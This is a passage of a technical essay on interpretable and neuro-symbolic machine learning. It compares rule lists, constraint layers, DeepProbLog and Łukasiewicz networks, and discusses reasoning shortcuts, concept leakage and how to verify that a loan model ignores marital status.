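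COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks, however. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. It may also be easy to match, since *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites a 2018 finding that such tools were no more accurate than people without expertise. Rudin claims more generally that simple models usually match complex ones on structured data with meaningful features. But in Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease test, the trees built by C4.5, an older learner, were much less accurate than the network. A better search for simple models might have found one as accurate as the network.

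Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) defend approximate explanations on practical grounds in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They point out that doctors rely on human experts whose explanations often don't match their actual reasoning. They cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they could see which parts of the image had influenced the system. They also cite studies in which explanations made people rely too much on a system or perform worse. An explanation's usefulness therefore needs to be tested separately from its faithfulness.

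Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, argues that approximate explanations can suggest scientific hypotheses for researchers to test. This is a good defence of what Zhou called extraction *using* a network, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why a network refused them a loan. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers such cases, where the two sides have opposing interests. Many different explanations can fit the same decision, so the applicant has little basis for contesting the one the lender picks.

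Readable models may also need explaining. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) found that paths through decision trees often include conditions that make no difference to the result. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) extends the concern to rule lists. In the list above, a 30-year-old man with one prior offence reaches the final rule, "otherwise, predict no arrest", which doesn't show why he got that prediction. He got it because he is over 23 and has at most three prior offences, and his sex is irrelevant. A short calculation can find such reasons exactly, because the rules are the whole model.

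### What each design guarantees

| Design | What holds on every input | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rule list or tree | The decision follows from the rules | Whether the decision is correct |
| Output layer with constraints | The outputs satisfy the constraints | Whether the outputs are correct |
| Neural predicates with a logic program | The answer is consistent with the rules and the predicted facts | Whether the predicted facts are true |
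| Concept bottleneck | The answer depends on the input only through the concept scores | Whether the scores mean what their names suggest |

CORELS, the algorithm behind Rudin's list, learns a rule list by minimising the share of training examples that the list gets wrong plus a penalty λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the training error by at least one percentage point. CORELS took under a minute to find a list for the Broward County data and prove that no other list scored better. The proof applies only to the training data and the chosen penalty, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on new cases.

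*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes output layers that enforce rules from penalties that only encourage them. The semantic loss is a penalty that grows as a network gives more probability to outputs that break the rules. The penalty applies only during training, so the network may break the rules on a new input. A constraint layer remains part of the network after training. To enforce "every dog is an animal", for example, a layer can replace the network's score for "animal" with the larger of its scores for "animal" and "dog". If the score for "dog" passes a threshold, the score for "animal" then passes it too. CCN+ is a layer of this general kind that enforces logical rules on all outputs.

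This guarantee holds even on inputs unlike the training data, where a fidelity score can fail. But a car that always stops would satisfy the constraint "if stopping, do not move forward" and still be useless.

**Neural predicates.** DeepProbLog, introduced in 2018, combines a network with a logic program. The network estimates the probability of each basic fact, and the program adds up the probabilities of all combinations of facts that lead to each answer:

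P(answer) = sum of P(facts) over all combinations of facts that give that answer under the rules

Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and the network gives these probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The car should stop if both are present (probability 0.18), if only the light is (0.72) or if only the pedestrian is (0.02), so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. An answer that no combination of facts supports gets a probability of exactly zero. With 21 yes-or-no facts there are about two million combinations, so DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a more compact form where it can. Related systems include NeurASP, which uses a different type of logic solver, and DeepStochLog, which uses grammars.

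In a concept bottleneck model, one network scores concepts with human names, such as "pedestrian", and a second, usually simple, model predicts the answer from those scores alone. The second model learns from data, so it is not bound by any particular rule unless someone adds one.

### Networks that turn into formulas

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, trains networks from which a person can read a formula directly. Łukasiewicz logic allows truth values between 0 and 1, with these definitions:

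- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x or y = min(1, x + y)

A network unit can compute logical operations such as "and" and "or" exactly if its weights are all −1, 0 or 1 and it sets any output below 0 to 0 and any output above 1 to 1. With two inputs of weight 1, a bias of −1 gives "and", and a bias of 0 gives "or".

A formula read from a network with whole-number weights can still be inexact. For example, a unit with three inputs, x, y and z, all with weight 1, and a bias of −1 outputs 1 on true-or-false inputs when at least two are true. This is an M-of-N rule, not a simple "and" or "or". Leandro's procedure splits such a unit into pairs and keeps the closest candidate. The candidates here have the form "(x or y) and z" or "(x and y) or z", and each is wrong on one of the eight true-or-false inputs. By a theorem from 1951, some longer Łukasiewicz formula matches the unit exactly,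 but this procedure doesn't find it. The formula for the whole network is exact only if every unit is a simple "and" or "or", or splits without error.

Leandro proves that, in deeper networks, the units that combine a block's output with its original input always pass this test if their biases settle at −1 or 0. The units inside the block may still need approximating, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the whole formula is exact.

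In tests on six datasets, Leandro reports one fully exact formula, from one run on MONK-3, an artificial task about classifying robots. The formula uses only body shape and jacket colour, and is right on 97.2% of the test examples. Leandro attributes the other 2.8% to noise, but the standard test set contains all 432 possible robots, without noise. The true rule also accepts robots with an octagonal body, a green jacket and a sword. There are 12 of these, which account for the 2.8%, so the formula probably describes the network perfectly but misses part of the true rule.

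The loss in accuracy was large. The same training method averaged only 71.4% on MONK-3 over ten runs. On heart disease, the three training methods averaged between 57% and 61%, while TREPAN's trees reached 81.8% on a heart-disease dataset of the same size. Leandro also presents a readable heart-disease formula with 85.0% accuracy. But the results table gives 60.0% for all ten runs of the method that produced it, so either the formula comes from another run or one of the figures is wrong.

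### Right answers from wrong concepts

A logic program can reason correctly from facts that its network has mislabeled. For example, a network that learns to drive only from examples of when to stop can label every pedestrian as a red light and still stop every time, because the rule requires stopping for both. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the answers are accurate and obey the rules but the concepts are wrong. If the system is then given rules for an ambulance that allow it to cross red lights in an emergency, it could drive at pedestrians.

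More data may not help. Suppose the answer is whether an odd number of three facts are true. Flipping whether each of the first two facts is true never changes the answer, so even a complete set of examples can't rule out a network that gets both backwards. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), researchers trained 30 near-perfect models of each of three types on this task, and all 90 learned shortcuts. When the task was adding two handwritten digits, 83% to 100% of models learned them. The share fell to zero on both tasks when the researchers made the networks read each concept separately.

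Shortcuts returned when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for DeepProbLog on that task and on real driving scenes.

| Task and training | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Adding digits, answers only | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Adding digits, three remedies combined | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Driving, answers only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, with labelled concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |

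The three remedies were labels for some of the concepts, a penalty for using too few concepts, and a requirement that the network reconstruct the image. None worked alone for DeepProbLog. In a separate test, training the network to predict both the sum and the product of two digits raised its concept score to 99.8. On the driving scenes, labelling the concepts raised the concept score by 21 points but lowered the answer score by about 3. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) needs much less labelling, using one labelled image per concept to determine which reading is right.

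A system can also obey a rule without learning what the rule was meant to teach. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, removed the labels from all images of the digit 6 and instead gave several systems the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when upside down. A system can satisfy this rule simply by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9. DeepProbLog avoided calling 93.7% of upside-down sixes "9" but recognised none of the sixes. DeepStochLog recognised 97.7% of them, and Takemura and Inoue's own system 92.3%. On a second collection of handwritten digits, these two systems recognised only 56.6% and 42.4% of sixes, respectively.

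Some failures that look like shortcuts have another cause. Takemura and Inoue also trained systems on only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network can satisfy these by reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading. With that sum added, NeurASP's accuracy on the digits rose from 41.1% to 97.4%, while DeepProbLog's stayed at 0.2%. Any reading that satisfies the original four sums gets 0 and 1 right, and these make up about 41% of the test digits, so DeepProbLog had failed to learn the sums, although Takemura and Inoue treat its result as a shortcut.

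*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) trained five types of model on artificial traffic scenes, then tested them with the rules changed to the ambulance rules. The scores are F1, with a maximum of 1.

| Model | Answers | Concepts | Answers under new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks (graded logic) | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
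| Concept bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP (pretrained image model) | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Both systems with built-in rules held up better than the ordinary network, but the CLIP-based model, which has no built-in rules, did best. Swappable rules are of limited use if the concepts they refer to are wrong.

### Information hidden in concept scores

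A related problem is concept leakage, in which a concept score carries information about something other than the named concept. Suppose a bottleneck model for loans has the concept "employed", and the network gives employed men a score of 0.9 and employed women 0.8. A reader would take both scores to mean "employed". But if the second model approves a loan when 10 × employed − 8.5 is above zero, it approves the men and refuses the women. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would stop this leak, but it may reduce accuracy, and a pattern across several rounded scores could still carry hidden information.

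Training for accurate answers rewards any useful information in the concept scores, even if it doesn't match the concepts' names. In the 2024 benchmark's digit-addition task, the concept bottleneck scored 0.89 on answers but only 0.44 on concepts, even with 100 labelled examples. Some information about the digits was therefore reaching the second model in a form that didn't match the concept names, which could be leakage, a shortcut or both. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes 2025 work on a further problem that arises when the second model is also learned, where its rules and the concepts can both be wrong in ways that cancel out.

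### Checking the network and the rules together

The 2024 benchmark includes a program that counts, before training, how many ways of assigning concepts would give the right answer on every training example. A count of one means that only the intended assignment fits. With complete data, the program found 6 assignments when the answer was "all three facts are true" and 24 when it was "an odd number are true". With a single example, the count for the odd-number task rose to 192. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) studies when symmetries in the rules, such as the interchangeable facts in these tasks, account for the alternative assignments. It warns that applying an earlier definition of symmetry to realistic tasks can give wrong and unstable results.

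A trained network may not have learned the intended concepts even when the count is one, as DeepProbLog's failure on the sums illustrates. A solver can check a trained network and the rules together, but a property such as "the car always stops for a pedestrian" needs a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which nobody can write. Marconato and colleagues explain that this kind of verification instead uses another trained network as the definition. If that network confuses pedestrians with red lights, the solver's proof may be valid without showing that the car stops for pedestrians.

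### A rule about loans

Suppose a lender's decisions must not depend on marital status, meaning that changing an applicant's marital status and nothing else never changes the decision.

The simplest way to guarantee that a lender's network can't respond to marital status is to remove it from the inputs or set it to the same value for everyone. This works even for an ordinary network and requires no rules. If the network still receives marital status, a solver can compare two copies of the network that share every other input and search for a case where their decisions differ. Showing that no such case exists proves that marital status doesn't change the decision, without extracting rules, but this only works for networks small enough for the solver.

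Extracted rules that only explain the network are much weaker evidence. Suppose the rules ignore marital status and match the network on 98% of applications, and still match it on 98% when marital status is switched in each one. The network's decisions on the two versions of an application can differ only if at least one of them differs from the rules' decision. So marital status could still affect the decision for up to 4% of applicants. The rules might also use marital status when the network ignores it, as ProPublica's linear model may have done with race.

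Some systems built symbolic from the start also can't guarantee that changing only an applicant's marital status leaves the score unchanged. An ordinary constraint layer checks the outputs for one application at a time, so it can't compare the scores of two applications. If a network reads scanned documents and passes facts such as "stable job" to a logic program, "Mrs" on the page can still affect the score even if the program never mentions marital status. In a Łukasiewicz network that takes marital status as a direct input, zero weights on every connection from that input are enough to prove that changing it doesn't change the score, even if the rest of the formula is only approximate.

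| System | What the proof covers | On which inputs | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without the feature | The network | All | Loses whatever the feature contributed |
| Network checked by a solver | The network | The declared domain | No loss |
| Extracted rules as explanation | The rules only | All | No loss, since the network still decides |
| Extracted rules as replacement | The deployed rules | All | 1.4 to 3.0 points below the network in Craven and Shavlik's tests |
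| Rules learned directly from data | The deployed rules | All | Similar to COMPAS; C4.5 was 3.0 to 13.5 points below the network in Craven and Shavlik's tests |
| Neural predicates with a logic program | The step from predicted facts to decision | All | Labelling concepts cost 3.2 points in the driving test |

None of these accuracy figures comes from lending, so they give only a rough idea of the cost.

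Even with a complete proof, marital status can matter indirectly. If 40% of married applicants and 10% of unmarried applicants work part-time, a rule that refuses part-time workers refuses married applicants at four times the rate of unmarried applicants, although it never uses marital status. Readable rules, whether extracted or learned directly, make this easier to notice because the condition about part-time work is visible. To limit the difference in refusal rates, the lender would need a rule about each group's approval rate, and would have to keep measuring those rates because they depend on who applies.
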